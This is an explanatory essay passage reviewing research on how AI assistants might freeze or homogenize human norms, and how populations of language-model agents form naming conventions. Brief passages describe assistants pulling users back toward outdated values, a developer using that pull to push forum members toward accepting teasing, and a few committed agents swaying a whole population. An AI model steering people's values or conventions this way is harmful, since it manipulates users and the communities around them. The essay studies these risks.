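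ORES may have had an advantage because it was trained on answers to much the same question the twelve editors were answering. Even so, the comparison shows how a model could preserve a bad habit. A model trained on people's past decisions will repeat their mistakes, and if editors follow its advice, their new reverts will seem to confirm that the advice was right.

### How a model could hold a norm still

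The Dutch editors could correct their model when they changed their minds. But if a forum's assistant keeps presenting last year's norm, and members treat its answers as evidence of what the others accept, that norm may persist after their views have changed. The assistant would be like the committed minority in a tipping-point experiment, except that it could take part in every conversation.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, studied this risk with a mathematical model. In it, everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a record of her values. The simulations represent values as points in a space with 60 dimensions, but a single dimension, such as how much teasing a person accepts, is enough to follow the argument. The main quantities are:

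- V, the user's current values;
- M, the assistant's record of her values;
- E, the values that would serve her best in present conditions, which can drift slowly or change suddenly.

At each step, the assistant's record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. The user's values change for four reasons:

1. She learns from experience, which moves her a fraction *w* of the way towards E.
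2. The assistant's influence moves her a fraction α of the way back towards its record.
3. Her neighbours in a social network draw her towards their average.
4. She changes a little at random.

Suppose that E drifts at a constant speed *v*. For one user, without neighbours or random changes, the rules are

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)  
change in M = λ(V − M).

Eventually the user and the record also move at speed *v*, each a fixed distance behind. The record moves at that speed only if λ(V − M) = v, so it trails the user by v/λ. Putting this into the first line gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and therefore

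E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w.

This is the result that Tomašev and colleagues derive, rearranged. They derive it for a single user, but it also holds for a population whose members all face the same drift and respond to it in the same way. Everyone then ends up with the same values, so the neighbours have no effect. With v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the distances are:

| Assistant's pull, α | Assistant's learning rate, λ | User's distance behind E | Record's distance behind the user |
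|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Raising the pull from 0 to 0.5 puts the user six times as far behind, but she is no further from her assistant's record. In the model, only her distance from that record determines how often she uses the assistant, and with the researchers' default settings she would use it about 95% of the time in each of the first three rows. They call this a trust trap, because the assistant still fits its user and so she has no sign that both are out of date. The last row shows that an assistant that learns faster does much less harm.

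The researchers also simulated a sudden, large change in E. People recovered quickly when α was 0.1, but when it was 0.5, they stayed far behind and kept using their assistants. The researchers describe this as value lock-in, but in these equations the lag is permanent only if E keeps changing. If E stops changing, the user and the record can both come to rest only at E. With w and λ both at 0.1, a user closes half of the gap in about 7 steps without the assistant's pull and in about 38 steps when α is 0.5.

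The basic model treats the best values as something outside the population. This may suit people adapting to a new technology, but it is a poor description of what "personal attack" means on a forum, where members mostly have to adapt to one another. In a second version, E also moves towards the population's average values at a rate κ. The speed of change is then

v / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)),

where *v* is now the speed that outside causes alone would produce. If κ, *w* and λ are all 0.1, the group changes at half that speed when α is 0 and at one seventh of it when α is 0.5. The assistants slow down their users, and the users then slow down the institutions they are adapting to. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

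### What the lock-in model assumes

Nobody has measured α, λ or *w* in real people, so the formulas describe what would happen if the assumptions were true, but can't be used to estimate how large the effect actually is. The model also assumes that every assistant pulls its user back towards her earlier values with constant strength. In the basic version, the pull doesn't weaken when she uses the assistant less, which seems especially unrealistic.

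Experiments give these assumptions mixed support. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk to assistants that took on particular opinions. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy and persuasive, which is roughly what the trust trap requires. But in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants moved away from the position an AI system had taken in 19.3% of cases. A model with a constant pull cannot represent such reactions, though some of them may have been due to chance.

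The model also assumes that following E is good. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that change can be harmful, for example when a society stops protecting human rights, and that assistants anchored in the past might then protect people. They propose weakening an assistant's pull when its user falls behind E, but somebody would have to decide where E is and whether people should move towards it. On the forum, a developer who thought that teasing was becoming acceptable could use this method to push members to accept it sooner.

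Keeping the record up to date raises fewer such questions, since it requires knowing only what members now think. However, an assistant for a whole group would have to learn this from something other than its own past rulings. One way is the Dutch page for strange ducks, where people report cases in which the model no longer matches what they mean.

### Do people who use language models become more alike?

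In the basic model, each assistant pulls its user towards her own past. This slows change but doesn't make users resemble each other. Real assistants might also make users more alike, because millions of people use the same few language models. Tomašev and colleagues extend the model by adding a set of values chosen by the developer, like those in a language model's constitution. In the extended model, these values draw everybody towards one point and make subcultures less distinct, even if people hardly influence one another.

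The clearest evidence that people who use these models become more alike comes from writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a language model. About half of those 55 used it little or only for information, and their essays resembled the ones written without it. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster apart from everyone else's. The share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than in the group without access. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the others were with theirs.

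Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it. Those who had no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, which would explain part of the difference. A second study by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. Three language models then revised the same drafts using the same comments. The students' revisions were small and changed the essays in different directions. All three models made larger changes in a common direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar, and they sometimes altered the conclusion. The study shows what happens if a writer accepts every change, which careful writers presumably don't do.

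The same researchers compared reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the reviews as generated by language models. For papers that had one such review and one by a person, the generated reviews put less weight on clarity and significance and more on whether other people could reproduce the results. Their scores were also about a point higher on average. This is closer to a change in a group's norms, because reviewers apply a shared idea of a good paper, much as Dutch editors apply a scale of article quality. But the study did not measure what reviewers believe. Human reviewers may still value clarity as much as before, and the only change may be that authors receive fewer comments about it.

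Other results suggest that models change how people express ideas more than the ideas themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared programs submitted to Kaggle contests from 2019 to mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but the paper found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems did. One example is the "random seed", a number that programmers choose so that others can reproduce their results. Almost any number would work, but many programmers have long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share using 42 has grown, as we would expect if language models learned the habit from old code and passed it on. This is probably the clearest example in this section of a model strengthening an arbitrary convention.

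*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that signs of an author's native language in research abstracts had weakened since language models came into use. The signs weakened further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts. The researchers consider this further weakening an upper limit, since most authors don't have a model rewrite everything.

### When longer comments look like agreement

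Some reports that communities have become more alike seem to be wrong. Researchers often measure how similar two texts are by using a program to turn each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculating how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that with some programs, the result depends mostly on how long the texts are.

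A study by Liu of 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit found that conservatives' comments became more alike, relative to their earlier trend, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Researchers who later re-examined the study tested its similarity measure by cutting the same long comments to 10 words and then to 150. Average similarity was 0.904 for the 10-word versions and 0.968 for the 150-word versions, a difference eight times as large as the change Liu reported. Conservatives' comments had also become much shorter from 2019 to 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Measured similarity fell as the comments got shorter and then levelled off, which looked like a rise compared with the earlier downward trend.

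In another test, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed the original topics and opinions but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, no clear difference remained. They found the same problem in 575,000 answers on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where answers on two technical sites seemed more alike after ChatGPT appeared because they had become longer.

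The two political camps on Reddit did become more similar to each other between 2019 and 2022, but this stopped before ChatGPT existed. Liu and Shu chose their corrected measures after they had seen the problem, so their own findings about the forums need checking too. But their criticism applies to many other studies. They found 12 that followed texts over time, and none of those they could verify had corrected the similarity measure for length.

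A well-known experiment by Doshi and Hauser held up better. People who had seen one story idea from an AI system wrote stories that were more alike than those of people who had seen none. The result held with all three programs Liu and Shu tried, though one common correction for the measurement problem made the effect appear to reverse. Experiments therefore provide fairly good evidence that language models can make writing more alike, but the evidence for whole communities is much weaker.

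### Opinions and expectations

The evidence about opinions is sparser and mixed. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), people and language models passed statements through a network. Final opinions were most diverse when only people took part. The mixed group seemed to agree faster, and negative opinions disappeared from it. But the researchers ran the human and mixed conditions only once each, so another run could turn out differently.

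In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial political topics in small groups while an AI system suggested messages. Using the suggestions more was not associated with changes in the diversity of opinion a person encountered or expressed. As the title indicates, the researchers think such help can make people less likely to separate into groups that already agree. A system that makes everyone's messages more polite could therefore expose people to more disagreement.

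None of these studies measured what people expect of one another. If people's writing becomes more alike, those expectations could change even if nobody's private opinion does. Suppose many members of the bicycle forum let an assistant draft their posts about teasing, and the drafts are more neutral than the members are. The forum would then seem full of people who don't mind either way. The 300 members who object to teasing might conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them, and stop saying so. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to ask members what they think the others accept, before and after members start using the assistant.

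## Do groups of AI agents form shared conventions of their own?

If many members of the bicycle forum let assistants write their posts, the assistants will mostly answer one another. They could then settle on ways of using words that no member chose. To study whether this can happen, researchers have had language models play the naming game, in which players meet in pairs and try to say the same name.

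Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the experiment that most later work responds to. A population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. Chance picked two agents at a time, and each received a prompt with three parts:

- *The rules.* Player 1 and Player 2 each pick a value from a list at the same time. If the values match, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each player wants as many points as possible.
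- *The memory.* The prompt shows what the agent and its partners chose in its last five interactions, and how many points it earned.
- *The request.* The model says which value Player 1 should pick, then gives a reason.

The list normally held ten letters, in a new random order each time. The prompt described a 100-round game against a single Player 2, although each agent's partner kept changing. The prompt did not mention a group, and agents had no incentive to bring the group into agreement.

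Populations of all four models tested still settled on one letter. In three of them, one letter was dominant by about the population's fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, populations of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of rounds, and agents could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

### How a group can have a preference that its members lack

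The letters are interchangeable, so populations should settle on each about equally often, but they settled on some far more often than others. Part of the reason is the agents' first choices. When Llama 3 agents can choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly start with A, and their populations settle on A.

A group can favour a name even when its members don't seem to. When the only names available were Q and M, agents with empty memories picked each about half the time. Yet M became the convention in all 40 populations of Llama 3, all 40 of Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 of Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it did so in 26 of 40. If both names were equally likely to become the convention, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the evidence of a group preference is weak for Claude.

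Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in Llama 3.1 by giving it different memories. It chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. Agents nearly always repeated a name that had just matched and switched to their partner's name after a mismatch. The letters came apart when an agent remembered two failures:

- An agent that had said M and met Q, then said Q and met M, chose M next 85% of the time.
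- An agent with the same history but the letters exchanged chose Q next only 45% of the time.

If the model treated the letters alike, these two figures would be equal. Once agents lean slightly towards M, choosing M produces more matches, and agents repeat names that match. A lean of a few percentage points can therefore grow until every agent says M.

A developer who tested one agent at the start of the game would have found nothing wrong. A version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text also showed this kind of bias, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant can't be the only cause.

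### How many agents does it take to change the name?

The researchers next filled every agent's memory with one letter and added a committed minority that always said the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. M is the stronger letter, meaning it usually won when agents started with empty memories.

| Model | To replace M with Q | To replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
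| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Only Claude's threshold came close to the 25% that Centola and colleagues found in human groups. Llama 3.1 populations gave up Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when committed agents were no longer a minority. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, with a larger population and a shorter memory than the other models, which had ten runs each.

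These results suggest that one person controlling a few agents could sometimes change what a large population says. The number of agents needed may depend on the word, and the results don't suggest any single tipping point for language models.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have been repeating their training text. Data leakage occurs when a model's training text contains the material used to test it. Social scientists have published many papers on coordination games, so an agent that recognised the game could copy the players described in those papers.

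Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a name that had worked. They were worse at predicting how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed out that the experiment's code cuts an agent's stock of names down to the last one that matched, which makes further matches more likely whatever the model does.

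Barrie and Törnberg thought it would be hard to tell recall from a new convention. Replacing the letters with odd symbols wouldn't hide the structure of the game. Researchers could invent a game that no model has read about, but they would also need to be able to learn something about people from it. They could also look inside a model for signs that it recognises the game, or measure how predictable the prompt is to the model. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people present a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that game theory predicts.

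In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended the rule about matched names as a standard part of the naming game. They said that the interesting question is how pairs that have settled on *different* names come to agree. On recall, they made three main arguments:

1. The models don't seem to recall the relevant result. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a population, all the models tested said one player, every time. With one partner, the best plan is to stick with the first name that works. If every agent did so rigidly, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree.
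2. Knowing that such games end in agreement doesn't tell an agent *which* name will win. The favoured names also differ from model to model.
3. An agent that had learned to keep the established name would not abandon it for a committed minority. Still less would Llama 3.1 populations drop Q with no minority at all.

These are good arguments that the models weren't reproducing a memorised story about a population. They don't rule out that the agents' habits, such as repeating what worked, came entirely from the training text. But a habit learned from text can produce a new result when many agents follow it. People also bring habits to the laboratory, and the simple players in the original naming game reach agreement without knowing anything about it.

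### Agreement without negotiation

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in several classic experiments. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not hold for the most capable systems. In the naming game, 24 agents chose among ten names, and a convention counted as formed when 95% of the last 50 interactions matched.

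Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. In six of them, the rule detected a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest it could. Bin Tareaf kept detailed records for five of these six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions by picking the first name in the list. They had nothing to negotiate, because they all saw the same list in the same order.

He then gave each agent its own random order. The five models still agreed on the same names as before, but now took 75 to 129 interactions. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. The agents therefore also shared a preference for certain names, regardless of their position in the list. Even with shuffled lists, every model that agreed did so faster than the simple players in the original naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions.

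Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the beginning, so the order can't explain their results. A shared preference for particular letters could explain some of them, as it does for A. It explains the contest between Q and M less easily, because agents had no clear favourite at the start.

Bin Tareaf also tested whether models were recalling known results by changing the payoffs of familiar games so that the usual choice no longer earned the most points. In the ultimatum game, one player offers to share 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people often refuse offers below about a third. In the new version, a player who refused received 40 points, so she should have refused anything less. Only one of the twelve models used 40 as its cutoff. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which roughly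 matches people's cutoff in the ordinary game, even though refusing would have earned it 40 points.

This supports Barrie and Törnberg's general worry, at least for games with a famous human result. But a model's ability to name a game when asked didn't predict how it played, which weakens the evidence they got by asking models.

The tipping results also differed from human ones. Bin Tareaf could estimate a threshold for seven models, and none of the thresholds fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. Groups running two of these models changed names when 20% of the agents were committed, and groups running the other five needed 30% or more. For two additional models, even 40% wasn't enough. He also describes a population of 24 Qwen3-32B agents in which six committed agents got all the others to switch within 162 interactions, but this was one run of one model, which he presents only as an illustration.

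Small changes to the prompt could also determine whether a convention formed. When Bin Tareaf described the agent's character in a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Telling agents running the smaller version of Llama 3.1 that they were self-interested raised the share from zero to 100%.

### Memory and who meets whom

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed neighbours. They compared networks that had short paths between all agents to networks that were more clustered or centralised, and varied whether agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. They ran 432 games of 1,600 rounds, with one pair playing in each round. The table compares the shortest and longest memories.

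| Network | Interactions remembered | Matches at the end | Rounds until the number of names settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered or centralised | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered or centralised | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The populations in the last row had settled into using several names, although the row looks efficient. Each cluster quickly agreed on a name and kept it. Agents that linked one cluster to another matched their partners less often, because their neighbours used different names. In general, populations kept more names when agents remembered more and when the network was clustered or centralised.

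A long memory can delay agreement because the agent keeps old evidence. Suppose an agent has only encountered M, and then its neighbours all switch to P. If it remembers its last two interactions, it will have forgotten M after two more, but if it remembers ten, it needs six more before P is the majority in its memory.

All 432 games used one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of its decisions to two other models, which made the same choice about 95% of the time. This is evidence that other models would make similar individual decisions, but weaker evidence that whole populations of them would behave alike, because the Q and M experiments show that a slight difference in the agents' choices can determine what a group ends up saying.

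Agents with no memory don't settle on a shared convention. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had populations of ten agents choose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. None of the 45 populations without a record of past partners' labels ended in agreement. When agents had this record and met at random, every population agreed at some point.

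Agreement did not always last. In one comparison, a middle-sized Qwen model and a larger one each reached full agreement in all 72 games. The larger model lost it in 3 games, while the middle-sized one lost it in all 72 and was in agreement at the end of only 31. One possible reason is that the middle-sized model gives too much weight to what it saw last. When its memory held two records of one label followed by one of another, it favoured the most recent label 92% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger model.

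Saab and Abdallah also tried pairing agents with those whose preferences were most similar to their own. Under this pairing, none of 27 mixed populations ever agreed, even though every agent took part in every round. A platform that mainly showed agents the posts of like-minded agents might divide them similarly.

Mixing models could also keep a population divided. One group combined two sizes of Qwen with Yi and TinyLlama. Under three of the four pairing methods that kept different agents in contact, it repeatedly ended with eight agents saying "sol" and two saying "vel", though each method was run only three times. An agent can see other agents' convention many times without adopting it. Yi agents agree readily among themselves, but in this group they adopted another model's label in at most 3% of the cases where it differed from their own.

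Agents that say the same word may give it different probabilities. Saab and Abdallah could read the probability that each model gave to every label. In one game all ten agents said "vel", but their probabilities fell into two separate groups. This is somewhat like the forum members who obey the same rule with different convictions, except that here the researchers could measure the difference directly.

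Agreement wasn't a sign of accuracy either. In one test, groups of six agents who met at random answered 100 questions on which the model was especially uncertain. All six agreed on a wrong answer in 28% of runs and on the right one in 14%.

### Inventing signals

Choosing a letter from a list is much simpler than building a language. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) used a game devised by David Lewis, in which two agents have to give meanings to signals that start with none. There are eight objects, which differ in colour, shape and size. In each round, both agents see four of them, but only the sender knows which is the target. The sender sends a short string such as "ABA", the receiver guesses the target, and both then learn the answer.

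A receiver guessing at random would be right 25% of the time. After 150 rounds with 27 possible signals, agents that could see only their last 20 rounds were right 66% of the time. Agents that also kept a private notebook were right 65% of the time, while those that shared a public table of successful signals reached 83%. With 25 possible signals, the notebook pairs reached 87%.

The agents could succeed without a clear vocabulary. Among pairs that saw only their last 20 rounds, six of the eight objects on average shared a signal with another object. The receiver often identified the right object anyway, because only four objects were in view and it could rule some out.

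All the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.4 mini. The main comparison used three runs for each kind of memory, and most results for other numbers of signals come from a single run. The agents played only in pairs, so the results don't show whether a signal would spread through a community.

### Do agents that match names have a norm?

A social norm in Bicchieri's sense requires normative expectations as well as empirical ones. There is some evidence that the agents have empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what their partners will do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices with two rules. One picks the name that the agent's partners have said most often, and the other picks the name that has earned the agent the most points on average. Suppose an agent has said P four times, while its partners said P once and Q three times. Under the first rule, it should switch to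 Q. Under the second, P has done badly, but the agent has no reason to prefer Q to any other name it hasn't tried. The first rule fitted the agents' choices better at every length of memory. The agents acted as if they expected partners to repeat themselves, though a model could also copy the most common name in its prompt without expecting anything.

Even if these are real expectations, they aren't about a group. The models that Flint Ashery and colleagues questioned thought they had a single partner, so they couldn't expect the members of a population to say M, even though an outside observer could see that they all did. That falls short of a convention in Lewis's sense. The agents are closer to the baboons that came to share a ranking of colours, perhaps without understanding that they were coordinating.

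In these experiments, researchers never asked agents what others would think of someone who used the wrong name. The naming game is also a poor test of this, because agents always do better by matching and have no temptation to break the rule. A better test would use a situation where agents gain by breaking the rule. Researchers could tell some agents that everyone still follows the rule but nobody minds any more if others don't. Agents that had been following a social norm should then become less willing to comply, while agents that had only cared about what others do should carry on as before.

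Bin Tareaf's experiments included a game with such a temptation, though not this test. Four agents could contribute points to a common pool that benefited everyone, but each did best by leaving the contributing to the others. In one version, they could also spend points to punish one another. In human groups, the chance to punish raises contributions, presumably in part because people learn what the others won't tolerate. With a typical model, the agents used punishment in nearly every run. But in four of the nine models he could compare, contributions by the last round were lower than in the version without punishment. The drop was largest in the models whose agents spent the most on punishment. Explaining this would require knowing whom the agents punished and how the punished agents interpreted it, but nothing in the results suggests that agents used punishment to teach one another a rule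 about contributing.
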